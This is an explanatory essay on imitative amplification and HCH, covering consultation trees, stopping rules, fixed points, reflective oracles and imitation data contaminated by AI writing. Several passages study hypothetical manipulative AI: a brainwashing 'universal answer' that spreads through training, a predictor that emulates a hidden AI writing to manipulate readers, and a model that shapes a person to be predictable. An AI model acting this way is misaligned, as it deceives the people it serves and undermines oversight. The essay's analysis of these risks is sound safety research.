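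Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. A commenter gave the example of a shared house at the start of the Covid pandemic. Its members trusted one another completely but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home. The price prevented a lot of argument because, however much people cared, they had been unable to tell how bad their choices were for the others. Wei Dai accepted the example but replied that finding that out is just more work, and HCH has free labour for it.

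Rohin Shah, another researcher in the discussion, added that a company has to teach its procedures to each new employee, whereas the designers of a tree could work out an elaborate procedure once and use it everywhere. Wentworth accepted this, but said the procedure should then be central to the proposals and people should be testing it. Shah had also noted that if each copy asks two questions, a hundred rounds of training approximate a bureaucracy of $2^{100}$ copies, or about $10^{30}$. Wentworth was less impressed by this argument, because in his experience bureaucracies get worse as they grow.

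Adding more copies also doesn't help if the problem is divided badly. Suppose Dana splits tonight's problem into questions about the monitor, the compound and the pressure in the mains. If the explanation is that a factory upstream has changed its cleaning schedule, a billion copies can work on her three questions without any of them investigating the factory. One copy might suggest doing so, but the copies above her would have to recognise that this suggestion mattered more than all the others.

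A bigger tree makes that harder. Wentworth imagined a copy far down the tree who ignores her question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive enough, each copy passes it on, whether or not it is true. The copies can pass up the wrong message in this way even if they all share the same goals. With more copies, there are more such messages, and the one that reaches the top will be more persuasive.

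When Wentworth pictured a tree of copies of himself, he imagined them declining to take part once they saw the arrangement. He thought a small team of them would do far better than he does alone, but he wouldn't trust most people's belief that an organisation of their own copies would run well.

### A copy of someone who has stopped learning

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and says most current AI systems lack it. A language model normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as the human brain does, thinks this limitation makes schemes that rely on imitated people unworkable.

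Byrnes argued the point in 2025 with Cole Wyeth, who had proposed a scheme similar to Christiano's loop. In Wyeth's scheme, a person takes advice from a slightly cleverer AI, under strict rules about which advice to accept. An imitator learns to act as the pair does, then takes the person's place and gets a cleverer adviser of its own. The safety of that step rests partly on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are unlikely to be dangerous. Byrnes objected that imitation could capture a snapshot of a person but not the way that person figures things out over weeks and months, so the scheme would lose that ability each time it replaced a person with an imitation.

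Wyeth replied that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. To test this, Byrnes brought up AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself.

1. Train AlphaZero until it reaches a rating of 2500, about the level of a grandmaster, and stop.
2. Show an imitator how AlphaZero played at every stage from beginner to 2500.
3. Freeze the imitator, so that its internal settings (its weights) no longer change, and have it continue the improvement until it plays at 3500.

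A player rated 2500 would expect to score about three points in a thousand games against one rated 3500. Copying AlphaZero as it plays at 2500 is easy, but Byrnes felt very sure that no imitator could improve from there to 3500 by itself. AlphaZero improves by searching through possible moves, playing millions of games and updating its weights, while an imitator has seen only the results.

Gwern Branwen thought Byrnes was overestimating the difficulty. He sketched how a language model could write out Go positions as text, look a few moves ahead, correct its estimates of who was winning and then learn from the corrections. Byrnes did not particularly object to the sketch, but the model in it does more than imitate, because its weights change as it plays.

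Wyeth first answered that the claim was certainly false for today's methods, and that language models couldn't match people in general until someone solved continual learning. When he realised that Byrnes was also asking about future imitators, he said that one of those would succeed. It might need to play about as many games as AlphaZero did, but it wouldn't have to copy AlphaZero's training procedure. It would still learn only by imitation, which would include imitating how people learn.

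Byrnes suspected that in practice designers would add another learning method to an imitator. That would make the system more capable but weaken the case that it is safe. Suppose an AI learns Pac-Man from players who are kind to the ghosts, and then keeps training to get a higher score. It will soon stop being kind. Cohen and Hutter's argument covers a system that only imitates, so it wouldn't cover this AI.

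He also asked why Wyeth would need his scheme if such good imitations were possible, since the designers could instead imitate one capable researcher and run a million copies at a hundred times human speed. Wyeth replied that nobody has lived for a thousand years, so it isn't clear what a faithful imitation of someone that old would do. A team of copies that were only faster than humans might also fall behind AI that other people had built in easier ways. Wyeth has since come to doubt that his own proposal is workable, because of a separate problem with limiting what an AI adviser can compute.

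### Whether notes can replace learning

Byrnes developed his case in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). He concedes that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could discover the learner's own method and run it. But a practical imitator has fixed weights, so it has to use its temporary working state to reproduce what another system achieves by changing its weights millions of times. He thinks a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying a subject already in the model's training data. He doesn't think it can imitate the month of study itself in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has written about.

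Byrnes argues that keeping notes wouldn't let the imitation learn a new subject. He imagines a model whose training data contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. The model can read a textbook while it works, but its weights stay fixed. To produce each new word, it passes everything it has read through a limited number of layers, and each layer can use only what the earlier ones have worked out. You can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices, and Byrnes expects the model to run out of layers. Its own notes don't help, because they are more text that the next pass has to process through the same layers.

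One reader replied that each word the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so a long chain of written reasoning can take far more steps than the model has layers. The reader added that, with the right training, a model might learn to write explanations that it could absorb quickly. Byrnes answered that no explanation, however good, could teach someone eigenvectors in so few steps. The reader became slightly less confident but still thought it possible, and suspected that AI could automate AI research without inventing a whole new field.

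Nobody has run the linear-algebra experiment, and some of Byrnes's supporting evidence is out of date. He wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models hadn't produced useful new concepts. Within months, a reader of another of his posts pointed out that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open research problem in mathematics, and models have advanced well beyond that since. Mathematics is no longer good evidence that language models' abilities are tightly limited. But those models also learned from rewards for correct answers, so their success doesn't show that imitation alone would have been enough.

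The objection matters less for Dana's night shift than for a giant tree. If Dana spends the next month learning about the compound, the utility can retrain the imitator on recordings of what she does afterwards, and it will catch up with her. But people want the giant tree to work out things that no real person has learned yet, so there are no recordings of anyone who knows them to train the imitator on.

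*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) rejects the loop of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) because Byrnes doubts that it could produce AI powerful enough to matter. He still likes another idea from Christiano's programme, an AI that judges each plan by whether a person would approve of it now, since the present-day person would object to a plan to brainwash them. The AI considers far too many plans for a real person to read, so it needs a learned stand-in, which has only the person's knowledge. Byrnes imagines an AI inventor considering whether to explore "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The imitated supervisor doesn't know what those are, so it can't say whether the plan is good.

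A reader suggested rewarding the AI for explaining itself until the simulated person understood. The reader argued that the AI must have built the new concept out of older ones, some of which should be easier to follow. A real supervisor could spend a few months on the lessons, but if Byrnes is right about imitation, the simulated one can't learn the subject however well the AI explains it.

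## Whether the chain of questions ends in an answer

Richard Kennaway questioned whether a tree of imitated advisers would produce an answer at all. Most critics assume it would and doubt only that the answer would be any good. "How does the recursion bottom out?" Kennaway asked in the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*. If Hugh, the person being imitated, responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect imitation of him does the same, and so does the imitation below it. If Hugh doesn't ask the machine, he has no use for it. And if some copy far down does answer alone, it is unclear what makes that copy different from the one above it, which asked for help.

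Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some habits fail. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, he creates an infinite tower of Hughs that never does any work. But he could answer the questions he can manage and split up the rest. If he is asked to prove a conjecture, he might see that he could do it given three smaller results, and ask for a proof of each. The copy who gets one of these might ask for three even smaller results, and a copy who gets one of those might see how to prove it. Although the copies are all the same person, one of them can stop asking because they have different questions to answer.

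The same goes for Dana. If she asks her copy "Should I close the intake?", the copy is as stuck as she is, but it can check the log if she asks whether anyone recalibrated the monitor this week.

### Ways to make the chain stop

Kennaway then suggested a rule that Hugh should ask the machine only questions that are smaller, in some well-ordered sense, than the one he received. "Well-ordered" means that nothing can keep getting smaller forever. Whole numbers from zero upward have this property, since a chain that starts at 5 can go down at most five times. Positive fractions don't, because you can keep halving them forever. So it isn't enough for each of Dana's questions to feel a little easier than the last.

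The proof in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* meets this requirement by putting a counter in the question. A copy who has to report the state of a calculation after 50 steps asks for parts of its state after 49, works out one more step and replies. The questions stop at step 0 because it is the starting position, which a copy can report without help. The proof for strong HCH in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* has no such counter, and its chain ends only because the proof assumes a calculation that finishes. Even a tree of questions that is certain to end can be hopelessly large, because these trees grow so fast.

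A budget directly limits how large the chain of questions can grow. Ought describes the version Christiano used in his implementation of ALBA, an early amplification scheme. Each question comes with a limit on how many people may work on it, including whoever receives it. Suppose Dana starts with 100. She counts as one, so she has 99 left and gives 40 to the question about toxicology. That branch uses only 15 and returns the other 25, leaving her 84 for everything else. A copy with a budget of one has to answer alone.

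However Dana divides the budget, at most 100 people work on her problem. But she has to divide it before she knows which questions are hard, and a copy with a budget of one may have to guess. The same question can also get different answers with budgets of 1 and 1,000, so the machine's answer is defined only for a given budget. Ought wanted a guarantee that some finite amount of work would be enough for any achievable quality of answer, and it treats HCH as the limit when the budget is unbounded. That limit exists only if the answers converge as the budget grows.

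Ought also considered a scheme with no final answer. Each question starts with a blank reply, and people keep improving it. Dana could read the current reply at any time, though she would still want to know whether it was likely to change.

The simplest rule is a fixed depth, as in cousin_it's tree of ten levels. Kennaway asked whether the last Hugh would know that he was the last. Under this rule he should, because he has no machine. The people one level up should also know that he is the last, because they ought to ask him only what one person can answer unaided. Vaniver suggested passing down a number that shows how far the original question has been subdivided, which would let them know this.

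Today's AI systems mostly stop in these crude ways. In *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems*, Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) find fixed depths, step limits and token budgets across several kinds of system that reason in repeated rounds. A fixed number of steps is too many for easy problems and too few for hard ones. Letting the system stop when it reports confidence doesn't help much, because its confidence is least reliable on the hardest problems.

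Guha and colleagues suggest instead checking whether the order of work still matters. Dana could tidy up her notes and then read a new lab result, or read the result first and tidy up afterwards. If she ends up with nearly the same notes either way, more evidence probably won't change them much. Guha and colleagues add that this doesn't guarantee the notes are right.

### What the definition allows without a stopping rule

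Christiano's definition of HCH includes none of these rules and requires only that $J = R^J$. Here $R^J$ is the person's answers when she consults the machine $J$, so $J$ must be a fixed point of the map that takes $J$ to $R^J$. Three imaginary people illustrate how much the result can vary from person to person.

Start with someone who asks the machine a yes-or-no question and then says the opposite. If the machine always answers yes, she says no, so the machine has imitated her wrongly. A machine that always answers no is wrong too. But let it answer yes with probability $j$. She then says yes with probability $1-j$, and the two match when

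$$j = 1 - j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad j = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose a person asks an AI that imitates her a yes-or-no question, then always gives the opposite answer. The only faithful imitation of her tosses a coin. Stopping the chain of questions at a fixed depth would not reveal this. If the copy at the bottom says yes when it has nobody to ask, the copy above it says no, the next says yes, and the answer at the top depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even.

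If someone repeats whatever the machine tells her, her equation is $j = j$, which every value of $j$ satisfies. The machine can answer yes, no or anything in between and still imitate her perfectly. As in Vaniver's infinite tower, nothing determines the answer because nobody ever does any work.

The third person answers easy questions without asking the machine. Suppose Dana has to report how much water the plant has pumped since midnight. She knows the total at midnight is zero. For any later hour, she asks the machine for the total an hour earlier and adds the latest hour's reading from the log. A faithful machine must answer zero for midnight, which determines its answer for one o'clock, which determines its answer for two o'clock, and so on, so there is exactly one solution and it gives the correct total for every hour.

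### Why there is always at least one solution

Real people are more complicated, but we can prove that a fixed point exists under fairly mild conditions. Suppose there are finitely many possible questions and answers, and Dana consults the machine at most $B$ times before replying.

1. Describe a machine by a list of probabilities, one for each answer to each question. The set of all such lists is closed and bounded, and a blend of any two lists is another list. Mathematicians call such a set compact and convex.
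2. To find Dana's chance of giving answer $a$ to question $q$, go through every course $\tau$ that her consultation could take. Suppose that in $\tau$ she asks $q_1, \dots, q_m$ and gets the replies $a_1, \dots, a_m$, where $m \le B$. Let $h(\tau, a \mid q)$ be the chance that she asks those questions and ends with $a$, given those replies. Then

$$R^J(a \mid q) = \sum_{\tau} h(\tau, a \mid q) \prod_{i=1}^{m} J(a_i \mid q_i).$$

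3. This is a polynomial in the machine's probabilities, so a small change in the machine makes only a small change in Dana's answers. In other words, the map from $J$ to $R^J$ is continuous.
4. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any continuous map from a compact convex set of this kind to itself leaves at least one point where it was. That point is a machine with $J = R^J$.

The argument relies on random answers, because without them there is no fixed point when the person contradicts the machine. It also doesn't establish how many fixed points there are. When the person repeats the machine's answer, every condition is satisfied and there are infinitely many fixed points.

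### When there is only one

A stronger condition rules that out. Suppose Dana asks fewer than one question on average, whatever question she receives and however the machine replies. Let $k$ be the highest such average, so $k < 1$.

Take two machines, $J$ and $J'$. Let $d$ be the largest gap between them, meaning that on any question we can arrange their random choices so that they give different replies with probability at most $d$. Let one Dana consult $J$ and another consult $J'$, and let both Danas make the same random choices. They behave identically until they receive different replies. Each consultation produces different replies with probability at most $d$, and they make at most $k$ consultations on average, so the probability that they end with different answers is at most $kd$.

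If both machines are fixed points, the Danas' answers are the same as the machines' answers. The largest gap between the Danas' answers is then both $d$ and at most $kd$, which is possible only if $d = 0$. So there is only one fixed point.

The same condition limits the size of the tree. On average, the person at the top is followed by at most $k$ people on the next level, $k^2$ on the one after that, and so on. The expected total is at most

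$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}.$$

If each person asks half a question on average, the average number of people in the tree is at most two, counting the one at the top. If each asks nine-tenths of a question on average, it is at most ten.

This condition is demanding, and Dana doesn't meet it because she makes three calls about one reading. But the chain can end without it. In her chess method from earlier, she asks about every possible move, perhaps 30 questions at a time, and the chain still ends if the rules prevent a game from going on forever.

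In between are people who usually ask several questions but sometimes answer alone. Suppose Dana answers alone a third of the time and otherwise asks two questions, and that all her copies do the same. Let $x$ be the probability that the whole chain ends. If she asks two questions, both branches have to end, so

$$x = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}x^2.$$

This equation has two solutions, 1/2 and 1. It also appears in the study of branching processes, which describe populations that may die out, such as people who share a surname. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) explains that the smallest solution gives the chance of extinction, and that the same holds for computer procedures that call one another. So Dana's chain has an even chance of going on forever. If she answers alone 60% of the time, she asks 0.8 questions on average, the chain is certain to end, and the tree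 has five people on average.

Two fixed points can differ on a question at most as often as its chain fails to end. When the chain does end, everything in it comes from people who answered alone or from people who built on those answers, so any faithful machine has to reproduce the result. In the example above, two fixed points could differ half the time.

### When Dana asks Omar and Omar asks Dana

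These results also cover a network of different advisers. If the question includes the name of the person who must answer it, one machine can imitate everybody, and the argument from Brouwer's theorem applies unchanged. Even if Dana and Omar consult each other, some set of imitations is consistent with what both would do.

Many of their loops are harmless. When Omar asks Dana how long the water takes to reach the first houses, she can work it out from a map of the pipes, so the chain ends with her answer.

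The chain of questions doesn't end if each person is hoping the other will decide. Suppose Dana will close the intake if Omar thinks she should, and Omar will tell her to do whatever she was already inclined to do. Together they behave like the person who repeats what the machine says. Both "close it" and "keep it open" are consistent with how they decide, and neither answer depends on the water.

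A worse loop can arise from a sensible question. Dana asks Omar whether anyone will be harmed tonight, and she will close the intake if he says yes. Omar knows that nobody will drink the water if she closes it, so his answer depends on what she will do. If she closes the intake, he should say no, but then she would keep it open. If $d$ is the probability that she closes it and $o$ the probability that he says yes, then $d = o$ and $o = 1 - d$, so both must be one half. Although the imitations are perfectly faithful, they choose at random whether to close off a town's water supply. Dana can avoid this by asking what would happen to people *if* they drank the water, since that doesn't depend on her decision.

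Usually each of them would have some opinion of their own. Suppose Dana decides alone a quarter of the time, always in favour of closing, and otherwise follows Omar's advice. Omar relies on his own judgment half the time, always in favour of keeping the intake open, and otherwise recommends whatever Dana would do. Let $o$ now be the probability that he recommends closing. Then

$$d = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}o, \qquad o = \tfrac{1}{2}d,$$

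and the only solution is $d = 0.4$ and $o = 0.2$. The highest average number of questions is three-quarters, so the formula allows up to four people in the average tree. The exact figure is 2.8.

If Dana always asked Omar, $k$ would be 1 and the formula would no longer apply. The chain would still end, because Omar would ask nobody half the time she called him, and the average tree would have four people. It would run forever only if both always asked. For a larger network, *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Multi-Type Branching Processes and Stochastic Context-Free Grammars* (2012) gives an efficient way to approximate the probability that the chain ends. The utility would first have to know how often each adviser asks each of the others, and the method assumes that whom an adviser asks doesn't depend on earlier replies.

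An imitator that can see who has asked what so far can also catch loops directly, which is why Vaniver suggested passing down the whole history of the question. If Omar sees that Dana's question to him began with the same thing he was about to ask her, he can tell her that he doesn't know how to make progress, an answer she can act on even though she hoped for more.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

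The loop over tonight's harm has the same structure as Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both could predict each other exactly, neither could settle on a choice. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) addresses this problem by introducing a device very like the HCH machine.

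A reflective oracle answers questions such as "Does this program return 1 with probability above $p$?" The program may itself consult the oracle, even about its own output. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$, but may answer at random if it is exactly $p$. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a program that asks whether it will return 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

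They prove that such an oracle exists for all programs at once, using an infinite-dimensional relative of Brouwer's theorem. They also give a more elementary proof for a limited set of questions, where each program can query the oracle only on questions in the set and only a certain number of times. In this proof, they write each program's behaviour as a polynomial in the oracle's probabilities, as in the argument about Dana. They then turn the search for an oracle into the search for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Any method for finding such equilibria will therefore find an oracle.

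Reflective oracles aren't unique either. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is an oracle that leads the players to it. If two friends want to meet at either the north or south gate and don't care which, one oracle sends both north and another sends both south.

The oracle narrows the possibilities more than HCH does, because it compares a probability with a threshold instead of giving a sample answer. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability above one half, then returns the oracle's answer. If the oracle answered yes 70% of the time, the program would return 1 with probability above one half, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time. The oracle can therefore only answer yes always, never, or half the time, whereas the HCH machine could answer yes with any probability.

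Fallenstein and colleagues extend the oracle to programs that may never finish. The probability the oracle uses must lie between the chance that the program returns 1 and the chance that it does not return 0. For a program that is certain to run forever, those limits are 0 and 1, so any probability is allowed. The same is true of an endless chain of Danas. A consistent machine has an answer for it, but nothing any Dana worked out affects that answer.

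*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses these oracles to construct players who can learn to play well against one another without knowing the game in advance. Their strategies are limit-computable, which means that a program can approach the right answer through a series of revised guesses, but in general nobody can tell whether the current guess is the last one.

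### Which solution training would find

Nobody can build an infinite tree, so designers would have to approximate HCH through training. Rafael Harth's comment on Christiano's post describes this as a sequence in which the first model learns to predict the person working alone, the second learns to predict the person working with the first model's help, and so on. HCH-P is the limit of this sequence, which nobody can reach because every step needs its own round of training.

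With perfect prediction, the model from round $n$ gives the same answers as a tree with $n$ levels below the person at the top. When Dana adds up the water pumped since midnight, the first model is right about midnight, the second is also right about one o'clock, and each round adds another hour. If the average number of questions she asks, $k$, is less than one, each round multiplies the gap between the model and the fixed point by at most $k$, wherever training began. Ten rounds therefore shrink the gap at least a thousandfold when $k = 0.5$, but are only guaranteed to remove about two-thirds of it when $k = 0.9$.

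Without such a condition, the starting point can affect the result. Hubinger writes that imitative amplification tends towards "the fixed point", which suggests that there is only one and that training will find it. cousin_it questioned both assumptions in the comments on Christiano's post, suggesting that one fixed point might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Another might be a machine that irrationally believes in God and insists that it can't communicate the proof.

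A made-up example shows how the universal answer could take hold. Suppose there is a message so persuasive that Dana repeats it if even one reply contains it. She answers alone 10% of the time and otherwise asks three questions. If a fraction $m$ of the model's replies contain the message, then after the next round the fraction is

$$0.9\,\big(1 - (1-m)^3\big).$$

If the message never appears, it stays away. But suppose an error in training puts it into one reply in a thousand.

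| Round | Replies that contain the message |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% |
| 6 | 31% |
| 9 | 90% |

Zero and about 90% are both fixed points, but training stays at zero only if nothing ever goes wrong. If Dana asked one question instead of three, the fraction would fall by a tenth each round and the message would die out. Nobody knows whether a message like this exists for any real person. A careful Dana would presumably not repeat a message just because one copy sent it.

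The same mathematics applies to predictions that influence the events they are about. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money based partly on the forecast. With the response curve they chose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. If the newspaper keeps revising its forecast to match how readers react, it ends up at 10% when it starts slightly below 60%, and at 90% when it starts slightly above.

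Whether the predictions settle depends on the training method as well as the starting point. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, compare replacing the whole prediction in each round with moving it a little way towards the latest result. For the person who contradicts the machine, full replacement never settles. A model that answers yes 90% of the time leads to one that does so 10% of the time, and then to 90% again. If the model moves a tenth of the way each round, it goes from 90% to 82% to 75.6% and approaches one half.

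Both methods hold the person's response fixed while they adjust the prediction. A system that could also raise its score by influencing her response might settle on a different prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the prediction with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point, even when only one fixed point exists. Such a system could favor replies that make Dana easy to predict, even if its predictions became somewhat less accurate. The loop that Christiano and colleagues proposed has less opportunity to do this because it trains on stored exchanges. However, it starts with a model that answers at random instead of one that predicts Dana working alone. When a chain of questions may never end, the two starting points could produce different systems.

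There is some evidence that AI systems get stuck in this way. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) examines HRM, a model that works on a puzzle by repeatedly updating its internal state. HRM has several fixed points and tends to settle on the first one it finds. If that one is wrong, it can stay there for a long time or forever. Giving the model more chances to guess, for example by varying the input or using versions from different points in training, improved its results. But HRM reaches these fixed points while solving a single puzzle, and nobody has looked for an equivalent in a model trained to imitate a person who consults it.

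Christiano agreed with cousin_it that HCH isn't uniquely defined if the questions can go on forever. If a bad solution exists, he wrote, somebody has to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a training method to find the right one by itself. The utility could train several imitators from different starting points and see where their answers differ, which would reveal some of the questions that have no proper base case. Agreement would be less informative, because in the example with the persuasive message, almost every starting point leads to the same 90%.

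## What happens when the person would ask an AI

Before Dana phones Omar, she might type the reading into a chatbot. It answers at two in the morning, and she doesn't have to admit to a colleague that she doesn't understand the numbers. If she does this regularly, a faithful imitation of Dana in 2026 has to include the chatbot's replies. The utility may have made its imitator by fine-tuning the same chatbot, and then the imitator is predicting something very close to its own advice. HCH gives the person such a machine on purpose, but here it ends up in the file without anyone planning it.

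### How many people ask

About 16% of American employees used AI at work every day in August 2026, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). About 32% used it at least a few times a week, and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but 8% to 17% in most other industries, which presumably include Dana's. So she may well ask an AI sometimes, but probably not every day.

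In a Gallup survey, 51% of AI users said they used it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research, and 39% for general assistance or problem-solving. Dana wants something like research from Omar, and she wants help with problem-solving from the engineer at the next desk.

None of these figures shows whether people ask an AI before they ask a colleague. The nearest evidence is in Kemp's (2026) *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*. Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing since they started using AI, but most reported no change in how much they collaborate. If Dana is like them, she still phones Omar, but she uses AI to read up on the compound first. An imitator trained on her calls from before she used AI would ask him things she now already knows.

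For some people, an AI has become the main adviser. The Independent's *How Americans are using AI at work* describes Gene Walinski, a 70-year-old who works in the electrical department of a Home Depot in Florida. About once an hour, he asks the AI assistant on his phone about a product he doesn't know well. Without it, he says, there would be "a lot of shrugged shoulders". An AI that imitated Walinski but left out the phone would be unable to help some customers whom he can help.

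### AI-written answers in data about people

Some of the records that imitators learn from now contain text written by AI. Researchers noticed this early among crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a detector on 128 summaries that people had written for a study that predated ChatGPT, and 320 written by ChatGPT. The detector flagged between 33% and 46% of the 46 new summaries as AI-written, depending on the threshold used. The earlier study had examined how people lose information as they pass a message along, which researchers can't learn from a machine's summaries.

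That was a tiny sample, and summarising is easy for ChatGPT. Later work found that the rate depends heavily on where people are recruited. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same short survey about drones on two platforms and recorded what people typed and pasted. They flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

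The suspected AI answers were longer and more alike than the others. When asked whom they would choose to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, compared with one person among everyone else. Six of the 46 chose Alan Turing. An imitator trained on these answers would greatly overestimate how many Americans want to have dinner with Turing.

Some accounts may have no person behind them. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an analysis in which chatbots appeared to have produced 16% of the Mechanical Turk data, but the other platforms gave little cause for concern.

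Asking people whether they used AI isn't a reliable check. None of Xu and Malkin's Prolific respondents admitted it, even those whose pasting showed they had. Another team promised about 800 Prolific users that admitting AI use wouldn't affect their chances of joining future studies. About a third said they had used AI on open-ended questions, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT conversations of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it had helped with only 1% of submissions, and that share didn't rise over the three years. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the ChatGPT-assisted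 submissions.

This is much better evidence than the earlier estimates, and it suggests that data from a careful platform is still mostly human. The true rate of AI use could be higher, because three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories Sehgal and colleagues didn't have. More than half of the submissions made with ChatGPT's help included its answer to a question about something like the worker's own attitudes or preferences. Of the submissions in which a worker had used AI against explicit instructions, 60 had a payment decision on record, and researchers paid for all of them.

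A low average is less reassuring when the goal is to imitate one person. If Dana is one of the few heavy users, a chatbot may have written much of her file. Her log is also office writing, and AI is more common there than in surveys. Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI* reports an average of 17% across the company and government texts in one study. Her employer might be happy for a chatbot to tidy her entries, but the imitator would then learn the chatbot's reasons for closing an intake along with hers.

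### Which Dana to imitate

The utility has to decide what happens when the imitated Dana opens the chat window. It could train the imitator only on her file up to 2022, so that she has no chat window to open. That file is large and contains no chatbot, so the definition isn't circular. But it leaves out her last four years of watching the river and, if the utility has since replaced its monitors, any examples of her using the new ones. It also doesn't show what today's Dana would do if the chatbot were down, since she may have lost the habit of working some things out for herself.

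Another answer is to give Dana one particular AI, frozen at one version. The imitator predicts what she would type, sends it to the frozen model, and treats the reply as an observation, as it would a call to the real Omar. This AI is the only one of her advisers that the imitator can consult directly at any hour without disturbing anyone. The definition isn't circular, since the frozen model answers the same way whatever the imitator does. The data exists if someone kept her chat history with that version.

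If the utility keeps the same version of the adviser, the adviser stops improving, and its mistakes remain part of what the imitated Dana would do. The utility also needs its own copy of the model, because the vendor may retire it. When a new version does replace it, the old chats are a weaker guide to what Dana would do, because they show how far she trusted a different adviser.

Finally, the imitated Dana could consult the imitator itself. *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* suggests that it may be most efficient to keep giving the expert the current version of the AI and to train it as she works. Dana and the imitator might then improve together. But no recordings exist until she starts working this way, and each update to the imitator makes earlier recordings less accurate. The imitator is also defined in terms of itself, as HCH is, so several different machines may satisfy the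 definition.

A utility could create this situation by accident. Suppose it lets the day shift use the imitator as an assistant and retrains the imitator every month on the latest logs. Dana's new entries then reflect the imitator's advice, but the next version is trained on them as though they reflected only her own judgment.

For the night shift, the frozen AI looks like the best choice, because it keeps Dana as she is today and the chain of questions ends at a real answer. The utility should just avoid using last year's imitator as this year's frozen model, because doing that a few times would gradually lead to the circular arrangement.

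### Predicting a person and getting an AI

So far, the designers have known about the chatbot that gives advice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers what happens when a powerful model that only predicts infers for itself that an AI is involved. Given the start of a document, the model works out what sort of world would contain that document and continues it accordingly. If the most likely author is an AI, an accurate prediction is whatever that AI would write.

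Hubinger and colleagues tried a small version of this with GPT-3.5. When the model wrote an article about the future of AI and then completed the byline, it gave the author as "an AI writer". When the byline came before the article, it gave the name Sophia. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because the model is very old and its fine-tuning may have inclined it to describe itself as an AI.

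Their chess example is more convincing. An exceptionally strong game recorded in 1990 almost certainly had human players, while one recorded in 2022 was almost certainly played by a program. Similarly, if an entry in Dana's log identifies an unknown compound perfectly within a minute of the alarm, the best guess is that she pasted it in.

An ordinary chatbot's answer might do no harm. Hubinger and colleagues worry more about an AI with aims of its own that writes to manipulate whoever reads the prediction. The predictor can imitate such an AI without having seen one in its training data, as long as it assigns some probability to one existing.

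Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a hidden AI that can fake any document its operators might ask for. If the operators ask for something that people would produce with a probability of 1 in 100, human authors are about a hundred times as likely as the AI. Now suppose they ask for a breakthrough that people would produce with a probability of only 1 in a million. Then

$$\frac{\text{probability that the AI wrote it}}{\text{probability that people wrote it}} \approx \frac{1/10{,}000}{1/1{,}000{,}000} = 100$$

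and the predictor should write what the hidden AI would write. It may not be clever enough to do that well. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that you wouldn't take advice from a human researcher who was trying as hard as possible to act like a hostile superintelligence, either.

This hardly affects Dana on an ordinary night, because nobody is asking her imitation for anything a person couldn't write. It matters most for a giant consultation tree, whose answers are meant to go beyond what any person could write. The argument assumes a system that only predicts, and Hubinger and colleagues weren't sure that this assumption fits chatbots, which developers also train on rewards.

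Hubinger and colleagues object to such trees because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is less likely to be human work than research that took a year. If a copy of Dana receives a brilliant reply the moment she asks, that is evidence that an AI wrote it, and each further step makes a human author less plausible. Amplification goes further by training the model on answers an AI produced. Hubinger and colleagues think some versions might be fixable but are pessimistic about the approach for predictive models.

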